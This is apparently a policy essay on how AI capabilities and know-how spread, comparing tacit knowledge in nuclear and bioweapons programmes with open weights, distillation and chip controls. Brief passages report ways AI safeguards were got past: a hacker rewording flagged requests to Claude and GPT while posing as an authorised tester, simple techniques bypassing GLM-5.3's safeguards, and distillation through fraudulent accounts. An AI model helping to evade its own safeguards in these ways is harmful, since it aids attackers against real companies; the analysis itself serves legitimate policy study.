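Published methods are ones anyone can read about, such as the transformer, which a 2017 paper introduced. Trade secrets are things a company has written down but doesn't share, such as its mixture of training data or its list of failed experiments. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or how to tell whether a training run that has started to go wrong will recover. A model that can find a flaw in a browser or speed up training code does work that used to require a trained person, so whoever has the model has some of that person's know-how.

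| Know-how | Can anyone withdraw it? | Can its holder withhold it? | Can policy slow its spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | Yes, before publication | Only by limiting future publication |
| Trade secrets | Not after a leak | Yes | Yes, probably by months |
| Tacit knowledge | No, but it fades without practice | Partly, since staff can leave | Yes, because people learn it slowly |
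| Built into a hosted model | Yes, except for answers already given | Yes | Yes |
| Built into published weights | No | Yes, before release | Mainly through hardware |

Tacit knowledge has traditionally spread slowly because people had to learn it from each other or rediscover it. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, finds strong similarities between the structure of human tacit knowing and that of neural networks. Nobody can read a network's skill off its weights as a set of rules, much as nobody can write down how to balance on a bicycle. But the weights are a file, so the skill can be copied even though nobody has put it into words.

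### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the best-known argument that a society can lose a dangerous technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which dies out if nobody practises it and passes it on. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, someone with all the documents would still have to reinvent much of the work. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

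Their first evidence is that the wartime physicists badly underestimated the job. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the extra work filled gaps in the physics, but most of it was practical engineering that nobody had foreseen.

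MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out major pieces of physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Factories also relied on designers to judge whether a scratch on a part mattered. The Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

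The third body of evidence is how long other countries took.

| Country | What its scientists started with | Start and first test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics | 1942–1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy | 1945–1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | Over twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952 | 5 |
| France | No earlier design to copy, as far as is known | 1955–1960 | 5 |
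| China | Soviet training and some shredded but legible papers | About 1955–1964 | 9 |

Documents alone did not make the Soviet and British scientists much faster than the Americans, even though both groups set out to copy a bomb that they knew worked. They repeated many of the same experiments. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a tested Chinese design and still took several years to master it. Iraq bought computers, furnaces and precision machines from Western companies, but had no bomb by 1991, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor and partly because it lacked skilled people.

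The United States itself later forgot how to make part of a warhead. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed* quotes a 2009 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the nuclear weapons agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", known as Fogbank. The agency had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. The loss helped delay the refurbishment of submarine warheads by more than a year. Los Alamos later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The new factory cleaned its ingredients better, and the original workers had never known that the impurity mattered.

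### How much the uninvention argument proves

Fogbank shows that know-how decays but that people can recover it. The agency told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that it had solved all the production problems and that the new material was as good as the old, if not better. Every country in the table succeeded too. The four that followed the United States took four to nine years, so lost or missing know-how seems to delay a determined government without stopping it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and might give others time to notice.

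They also give three reasons why the argument has limits. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which gives a new programme reason to persist. Engineers can learn relevant skills in nuclear power and conventional weapons work. A group that wanted only one crude device and could buy the nuclear material might find a simpler route than any government has taken.

An American experiment supports the last point to some degree. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. By 1967 three young physicists had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. But they never had to build it, and most of the trouble at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union arose in building the bomb. The experiment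 suggests that explicit knowledge is enough to produce a plausible design on paper, but it does not settle most of what MacKenzie and Spinardi claim.

Their witnesses also had a motive, because weapons designers in the 1990s were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to say that nobody could do their job from books and computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few designers who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had reason to defend their programs. The timings are also weak evidence, because all the countries in the table had to produce uranium or plutonium as well, which was a huge industrial job, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The timings for hydrogen bombs point the other way, since three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen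 bombs made the step faster than it had.

In a critical review, Brian Martin complains that the two sociologists talked to weapons designers and ignored the peace movement, which never accepted that nuclear weapons were here to stay. The omission matters because loss of skill is only one of their three conditions for uninvention, along with control of nuclear materials and a change in what governments want. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends this idea by treating a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and meanings that a country would have to take apart together. Losing the skills can therefore make a political decision to disarm more durable, but can't replace it.

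### Biological weapons programmes that had the documents

Biology is a second test, because the relevant literature has been open for much longer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that documents, money and equipment were rarely enough to make bioweapons. Living organisms behave differently depending on who handles them, so teams needed people who had worked together for years and managers who let them talk to each other.

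Secrecy made this harder. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty it had signed. To hide it, officials kept scientists in separate compartments, where they couldn't easily learn from each other. Iraq's much smaller programme never got beyond crude agents. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but when it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo in 1993, it harmed nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

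These cases may be too reassuring, since a few failed groups are weak evidence about the next one. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained a potent powder, and the FBI concluded that a government scientist with decades of experience in anthrax research had sent them. That fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but it also shows that one person with the right skills can be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the same barrier when they say that AI may make information easier to get but that an attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how.

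### How know-how about AI spreads

Know-how is harder to lose in AI than in nuclear weapons. A bomb designer could test an idea only when a government paid for an explosion. Someone with eight chips can test a small change to a training recipe within days, so thousands of students and hobbyists get regular practice. A finished model can also stay usable if people lose the skills that produced it. A warhead deteriorates, and someone has to judge whether it still works, but a weights file will still run in thirty years if somebody keeps the software.

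Running a very large training job is closer to the nuclear case. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. People learn to handle such failures by dealing with them, and few organisations can afford runs this large. If governments stopped large runs for a decade, some of this skill would probably fade. But Meta published its team's logbook, so anyone can now read part of what those engineers learned.

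Publication is the main reason to expect know-how to spread. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the core techniques are well known, which probably helps keep the lag of open-weight models to months. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has also published detailed reports on its own methods, so public knowledge of methods would keep growing even if every American company stopped publishing.

People also take know-how with them when they change jobs. All eight inventors of the transformer left Google, several of them to found companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In California, where much of the American AI industry is based, courts do not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Departing researchers may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but they still know which kinds of experiment tend to fail, and courts cannot remove that knowledge.

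A government could restrict the movement of researchers across borders, and Kapoor and Narayanan say supporters of tighter control should state their position on this and other measures. A precedent from the 1950s is discouraging. The United States suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies, kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then sent him to China, where he led the missile programme. Restrictions would also come too late in many cases. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

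### What the leading laboratories keep to themselves

American companies now publish less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how the company built its dataset, citing competition and safety.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's 2026 assessment, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its own conclusions depended on the missing parts. METR reported that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Since Anthropic made the cuts to avoid speeding up other developers, it presumably thinks its rivals don't know these things. This secrecy also makes it harder for governments to learn how fast the technology is moving.

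The value of a secret depends on how long it lasts. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year and a company keeps each improvement secret for six months, until others find it independently. Its models then get about 2.4 times (6^0.5) as much out of each unit of compute as its rivals' models. If secrets last three months, the advantage is about 1.6 times. This advantage matters to a company competing for customers, but a rival with more chips can make up for it, so secrecy alone probably can't keep an ability from a well-funded competitor for long.

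Governments are much less successful at restoring secrecy than at preserving it. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the lawsuit ultimately failed, drew attention to the article and partly confirmed what it said. A student then found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

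Rivals can learn from what stops being published. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If leading AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on a line of research, competitors would probably look into it, though knowing where to look is much less useful than knowing what works.

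### How many people can advance the frontier

The number of people with the relevant skill matters because governments can track a few hundred people more easily than a few hundred thousand. Barnett, citing the agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025, calls the number of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier "relatively small". He infers that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

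This seems right for the very best researchers, but "relatively small" is a judgement that depends on what the people have to do. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, and may take a fairly modest team. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists roughly 200 contributors, and not all of them would have been indispensable. If 5,000 people in the world had comparable skills (an invented number), they could staff 25 such teams. Inspectors could perhaps follow 5,000 people if those people's governments cooperated, but they would struggle to prove that none of them worked on an undeclared team. Barnett adds that researchers might move to states that refuse to cooperate, and that a state may be as unwilling to open a classified research programme to inspectors as it is to open a military data centre.

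The number of skilled people is also growing. A nuclear weapon designer took five years to train inside one of two American laboratories, whereas universities around the world teach machine learning and their graduates can practise on open models. The scarcity of skilled people is therefore probably not a fixed feature of AI, and most countries are currently trying to reduce it.

### Distillation

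Keeping a model on a company's servers protects its weights, but customers still see its answers, and a competitor can learn from them. In distillation, a developer writes a large number of questions, collects the answers of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can also learn how to solve the problems. The developer doesn't find out how the teacher's makers trained it, but it gets the benefit of their work cheaply, because good worked examples are among the most expensive things to produce.

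In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with the model. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $800,000, while a large training run costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The answers would make up only about 0.2% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, but text like this matters mostly in the later stages of training, where developers use much less data.

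Companies can make distillation harder. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its reasoning models since 2024, partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic and others look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of accounts sending similar questions at the same hours, and close those accounts. A careful competitor can respond by spreading its questions across more accounts and hours, buying access through resellers, or collecting answers that ordinary users have posted online. Closing an account also doesn't recover the answers already sold to it.

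In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the administration would share information about these campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Sharing information helps because each company sees only the accounts on its own service, and a competitor that loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. Penalties are harder to apply to a company in China unless it wants American customers or chips.

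It is unclear how much this could lengthen the lag, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on answers from American models. If their models lag by only two to six months partly because they distil, better defences might add some months. But a model that gives the public useful answers gives them to competitors too, and the only sure way to prevent that is to stop selling access. Companies and governments can therefore slow distillation, but they can't end it without losses they would not accept.

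### When a model supplies the skill

So far people have needed help from other people, or years of practice, to acquire tacit knowledge. A capable model might replace some of that help and practice, and researchers have tried to measure this in biology.

AI models can already answer some questions that experts used to learn to answer mainly in the laboratory. In April 2025 researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in experiments, with answers that are hard to find online. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Some of what people call tacit knowledge is apparently knowledge that few people have published in one place.

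Two trials published in early 2026 show that answering biology questions well is different from doing laboratory work. In one, run by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with access to language models answered questions about four times as accurately as those with only the internet. In the other, run by Active Site, 153 novices spent the summer of 2025 trying laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

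The laboratory result is only partly reassuring. The percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The most favourable was growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of those without models. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Current ones are much stronger, so it can't show that the barrier still holds at the end of 2026.

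Tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier in fields where all the work happens on a computer. Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK under the supervision of a researcher who wasn't an expert in the relevant mathematics. AI research is also mostly done on a computer, and if METR is right, models already account for most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Barnett concludes that once AI systems can automate the research, restrictions aimed at human researchers will be far less effective. Even if a government persuaded every leading specialist to stop, anyone with a good research model and enough chips might still be able to continue the work.

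If such a model were open-weight, anyone who copied the file would have a research assistant, without a five-year apprenticeship or anyone having to move between laboratories. Tacit knowledge would then slow the spread of AI research much less than it slowed the spread of the bomb, and the number of chips would matter more than the number of experts.

People may meanwhile lose some of their skill. American weapons designers stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958 and relied more on computer programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that their colleagues began to believe the calculations completely, especially as older staff left. A later test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The same could happen at AI companies if their staff stop running experiments themselves. Having people repeat some of the models' work could guard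 against this, but it takes time, and a less careful competitor would get further ahead.

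## What follows for policy if a feature is fixed

When anyone can copy a model, and the model supplies much of the skill its users lack, governments will struggle to keep a dangerous ability from people for long. Some writers conclude that governments should stop trying and prepare for everyone to have it. Others accept most of the same facts but argue that governments should impose controls soon, while they still can.

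### From "cannot deny" to resilience

The case for giving up on denying access to AI abilities is that no government can do it for long. Nobody can recall published weights, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and many countries have skilled developers. Trying to deny access takes licences, inspections and secrecy, which do more damage than a few months' delay is worth. On this view, governments should build resilience instead, because better defences protect people no matter who has the technology.

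In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desk computer.

Only the claim about access concerns something policy can't change. The claim that delay isn't worthwhile is a judgement about its benefits and drawbacks, and it could be wrong even if every dangerous ability eventually spreads. The word "instead" also implies that a government can't both delay an ability and prepare for it.

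Kapoor and Narayanan give the most careful version, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. In their view, the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly ordinary and export controls on chips modest.

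Kapoor and Narayanan worry most that controls would have to keep tightening. A rule that stops one company's model doesn't stop the next developer's, so officials would move on to open weights, then to approving each release, then perhaps to restricting where researchers can travel. The nuclear regime, by contrast, did not need rebuilding every few years. They therefore ask supporters of control to say where the tightening would stop.

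They also call denial brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheap could undo it, leaving a society that had relied on denial badly prepared. Resilience relies on many measures, and they suggest paying people who report software flaws, using AI to test the security of schools and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking dangerous materials.

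### Using the delay

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a middle position in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI may soon help terrorists hack power grids or make pathogens, but doubts that governments can withhold such abilities indefinitely. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but any given ability gets cheaper every year. Export controls can reduce the number of countries able to build the largest computing clusters, but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

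She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen this buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, which she supports for short periods, or by predicting the ability earlier. Suppose a company discovers an ability two months before releasing a model, and open-weight models match it six months after the release. Defenders who hear of the discovery at once have eight months to prepare. A correct forecast made six months before the discovery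 would give them fourteen months without restricting anyone.

She admits that the buffer may be too short, that several threats could arrive together, and that someone could find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse and is less confident that people can adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. In its scheme, developers create an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier, for instance through international prosecution of hackers. Defence stops the use from succeeding,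 for instance by patching software. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for instance with backup power for hospitals.

Suppose attacks on hospitals would cause $500 million of damage a year. If avoidance, defence and remedy each independently cut the remaining damage by 30%, $172 million remains (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If one of them fails completely, the damage rises to $245 million. A single control that prevented two thirds of the damage would work about as well, but if it failed, the damage would be the full $500 million.

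Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as the capacity to go through a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. Their example of smoking, where it took decades to act on widely understood dangers, suggests that one cycle can take far longer than any lag between AI models. They treat adaptation and control as compatible. They recommend staged release to give people time to adapt, and point out that governments fighting climate change pay both to cut emissions and to adapt to warming, with about 27% of climate finance going to adaptation.

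### The argument for acting before it is too late

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Because some changes cannot be undone, he recommends acting before they happen. The restraint he has in mind follows the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement, which would keep large groups of chips in monitored data centres.

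Barnett wants governments to keep this option available without imposing it now. He proposes that they record where AI chips are, require new chips to confirm their location before they work, encourage small buyers to rent computing power, and make companies report what their models can do. He lists 15 developments that could remove the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
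|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Someone defeats the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | None |
| Compute thresholds | None | Training across scattered clusters; failure of limits on research | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that get stronger by running longer |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Development; release; release of models that can run without people |
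| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces agreements | Society depends on AI or supports its development; world politics shifts | None |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements and don't include times or costs. "Almost impossible" fits algorithmic methods that people have already published, but governments can still affect how quickly new ones arrive. This row is therefore a reason to slow algorithmic progress early if governments want compute thresholds to last. It doesn't show that slowing progress later would be useless.

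States' refusal of inspection is a political choice, so it seems reversible. Barnett points to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But the START talks took nine years, from 1982 to 1991, to produce a treaty, and AI companies would release many generations of models in that time. States can also stop cooperating after they agree, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START.

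The rating for defeated monitoring is more misleading. Governments could repair the monitoring or, as a last resort, unplug the chips, but a developer who evades monitoring could train a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to reverse. The table also records which developments can cause others. By Barnett's account, eight of the other fourteen developments can directly lead to such a model. Governments therefore can't safely postpone every problem rated reversible.

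Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early because a clear warning might come too late. That advice depends on early action having small drawbacks. Suppose it costs $10 billion over five years to track chips and develop monitoring, and there is a 5% chance that governments will want to restrain AI in that time. The preparations are worth the money if being able to restrain AI would then be worth at least $200 billion, which is a low bar if the alternative is a catastrophe that kills millions. The larger drawback is probably that governments could use a register of chips and their owners for other purposes. Irreversibility alone also isn't a reason to prevent something, since publishing a vaccine recipe is irreversible too.

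Barnett worries mainly about the next and most capable models, which a few companies and states can build, while Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly about criminals using abilities that have already spread. A government could therefore monitor the largest clusters to address Barnett's concern and pay for hospital security to address Kapoor and Narayanan's. The two approaches conflict when efficiency gains let small developers train the models Barnett fears, because his threshold must then keep falling to cover the same ability on smaller and smaller clusters.

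### How much harm a few months prevent

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, is the nearest thing to an experiment on this question. On August 14, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Defenders thus had about twenty weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

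The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Only flaws that defenders found in the first seven or eight weeks had the full 90 days before GLM-5.3 became available.

The best evidence on how defenders used the time comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large American technology firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws found fewer in these firms' code and moved some of their effort to other firms, which probably helped those firms too.

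The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure didn't change, but their share of all disclosed flaws fell by about two thirds because defenders disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Whether early access prevented harm depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have found once they had GLM-5.3, and nobody has measured that. American and foreign firms may also have differed in other ways during those months.

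Counts of discovered flaws are even weaker evidence. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that participants in Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and couldn't reconcile its entries with a claimed 421 fixes in the original software. VulnCheck suspected that AI had helped write the ledger without proper human review, though it still considered AI very useful for finding flaws.

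October also brought so many serious flaws and break-ins that people called it "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes them as evidence that AI has given attackers an edge. Weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by this but admits he is nervous, and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

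Reports of flaws also rise when defenders search more, so one bad month can't settle the matter. Researchers would learn more from insurance claims and hospital shutdowns than from counts of flaws. They could compare organisations whose suppliers had early access with similar ones whose suppliers didn't, before and after each strong open-weight release.

A temporary gain can still be worth having. In the same newsletter that calls denial unwinnable, Uren defends police operations against criminal hacking services, even though one service came back within three months and another within about five. He compares the work to mowing a lawn, because each disruption makes criminals spend time and money rebuilding. Limits on access should be judged the same way, and a delay of a few months may be enough to justify them.

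Delay helps much less in biology. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in the United States and Europe. A six-month delay would end before such a vaccine was ready.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Building resilience works best when defenders benefit from AI at least as much as attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders benefited at least as much from earlier tools for finding flaws, but admit that for a time on the early internet, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

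Giving defenders a head start can also help attackers, because more searching for flaws means more published fixes, and GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from such fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that its fastest attempt took only 12 hours. They make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall. They propose the ordinary remedies of keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, which may be too slow.

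Cost may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that as the best AI tools need more computing power, defenders may be unable to afford them for all their systems, while an attacker needs to pay for only one target. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $20,000, about what Anthropic's researchers spent on OpenBSD. A company that uses 500 programs would pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just one.

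Sharing the cost can reverse this calculation. If 10,000 companies use the same 500 programs and split the $10 million, each pays $1,000. No company wants to pay for everyone else, so governments could fund searches of widely used software. These searches wouldn't protect a hospital's own unusual software or badly configured machines, which attackers may target next.

Controls on access can also leave defenders worse off. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained in mid-2026 that the United States had denied defenders its strongest model just as attackers got a nearly comparable one with open weights. He expects criminals to sell access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords, so their customers would not need to buy chips. The government soon restored access to Mythos 5, so his complaint is mainly a reason to exempt defenders from any future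 restriction.

Not all attackers need AI's help. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He claimed to be doing authorised security tests, and in more than 1,000 sessions the two models flagged his requests ten times. He could continue by rewording them. The case suggests that ordinary companies need to be resilient, since this hacker needed neither a frontier model nor open weights. To see whether attackers or defenders are gaining, researchers could track how long attackers take to exploit newly disclosed flaws and how long small organisations take to patch them.

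### Whether rival states can cooperate

Together, the United States and China could delay the spread of an ability for much longer than either could alone. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. In one essay, Kyle Chan suggests common safety guidelines for models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and a hotline for crises in which a third party disguises where an attack came from. Common guidelines would stop criminals from choosing the less restrictive country's models.

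Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, supports these steps but doubts they will be enough. He points out that laboratories and computers lack the distinctive physical footprint of nuclear plants. Qi Haotian thinks cooperation could grow if it starts with specific dangers and small steps, and doesn't hold back poorer countries' development.

O'Hanlon's point applies strongly to secret programmes and much less to published models. Anyone can see whether a company has posted its weights, so two governments that agreed to a waiting period before release could check each other without inspectors. The agreement would not require either government to stop its companies from building or selling better models.

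Z.ai's two-week wait suggests that a Chinese developer will accept some delay for safety. But two weeks is short, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals during their work on Firefox. Both governments could reasonably test cooperation by requiring developers to warn software makers and then wait 60 or 90 days before publishing such a model. If the companies complied for a year or two, the case for relying on resilience alone would be much weaker.

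### What controls cost in liberty

The marks that Kapoor and Narayanan use to identify an extraordinary intervention apply to particular policies as follows.

| Measure | Acts before proven harm | Burdens people not responsible for harm | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order against Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, all users lost access | Yes |
| A law requiring a licence to publish strong models | Yes | Yes | No |
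| A law requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders | Yes | Yes, but lightly | No |
| Public money for hospital security | Yes | Only as taxpayers | No |

The June order does worst, which matches most people's judgement of it. But DNA screening, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, has the same marks as a licensing law, even though it is much less restrictive. Screening delays a few orders, whereas a licensing law could stop people from publishing their work. Kapoor and Narayanan partly allow for this by counting an intervention as more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative would work. Their case against controls therefore depends partly on how strong resilience is, so it is weaker for pathogens, where resilience is slow to build, than for software.

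The prediction that controls would keep tightening has some support. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. By 2024, according to an estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule aimed at GPT-3's level of ability would have applied to one company at first and soon to dozens.

Barnett says that under his own plans, governments might have to ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic if developers learned to train dangerous models across small clusters. He hopes to limit this monitoring by restricting the research that would make it necessary, but that is another restriction on people who have harmed nobody.

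Controls have not always tightened over time. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept more FBI surveillance, but the US government relaxed its encryption controls within a decade. Legislators could reduce the risk of controls steadily tightening by giving each one an expiry date and making officials report every year how many people it covers and what it has prevented. If the number covered kept growing without measurable benefit, Kapoor and Narayanan would be right about that risk.

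### Refusals that end and chokepoints that disappear

People on both sides sometimes mistake what governments refuse to do today for something they can never do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recount that the US administration showed interest in restricting AI in April 2026 but settled for a voluntary review in early June, less than two weeks before its order against Anthropic switched off a leading model.

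The same mistake can make resilience look easier than control. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies with one decision. Congress could pass a licensing law or fund hospital security, but if a divided Congress counts as a permanent obstacle to licensing, it should count as an obstacle to that funding too.

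The opposite mistake is to assume that a current chokepoint will last. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium ore. American and British officials were buying up the world's known supplies. The Soviet Union found enough low-grade ore in its own territory and in occupied Eastern Europe, and tested a bomb in 1949.

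Control of advanced chips is stronger than control of uranium ore was, because ore can be dug out of the ground but chip factories have to be built. Barnett is still right that governments have to preserve the concentration of chip production, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a plan that depends entirely on it could fail suddenly.

Suppose a chip control keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals for five years, and defences against that ability take four years to build. A government that starts building them at once will finish a year before the control fails. If it waits until the control fails, it will be unprotected for four years, as it would have been without the control, but five years later and against stronger models.
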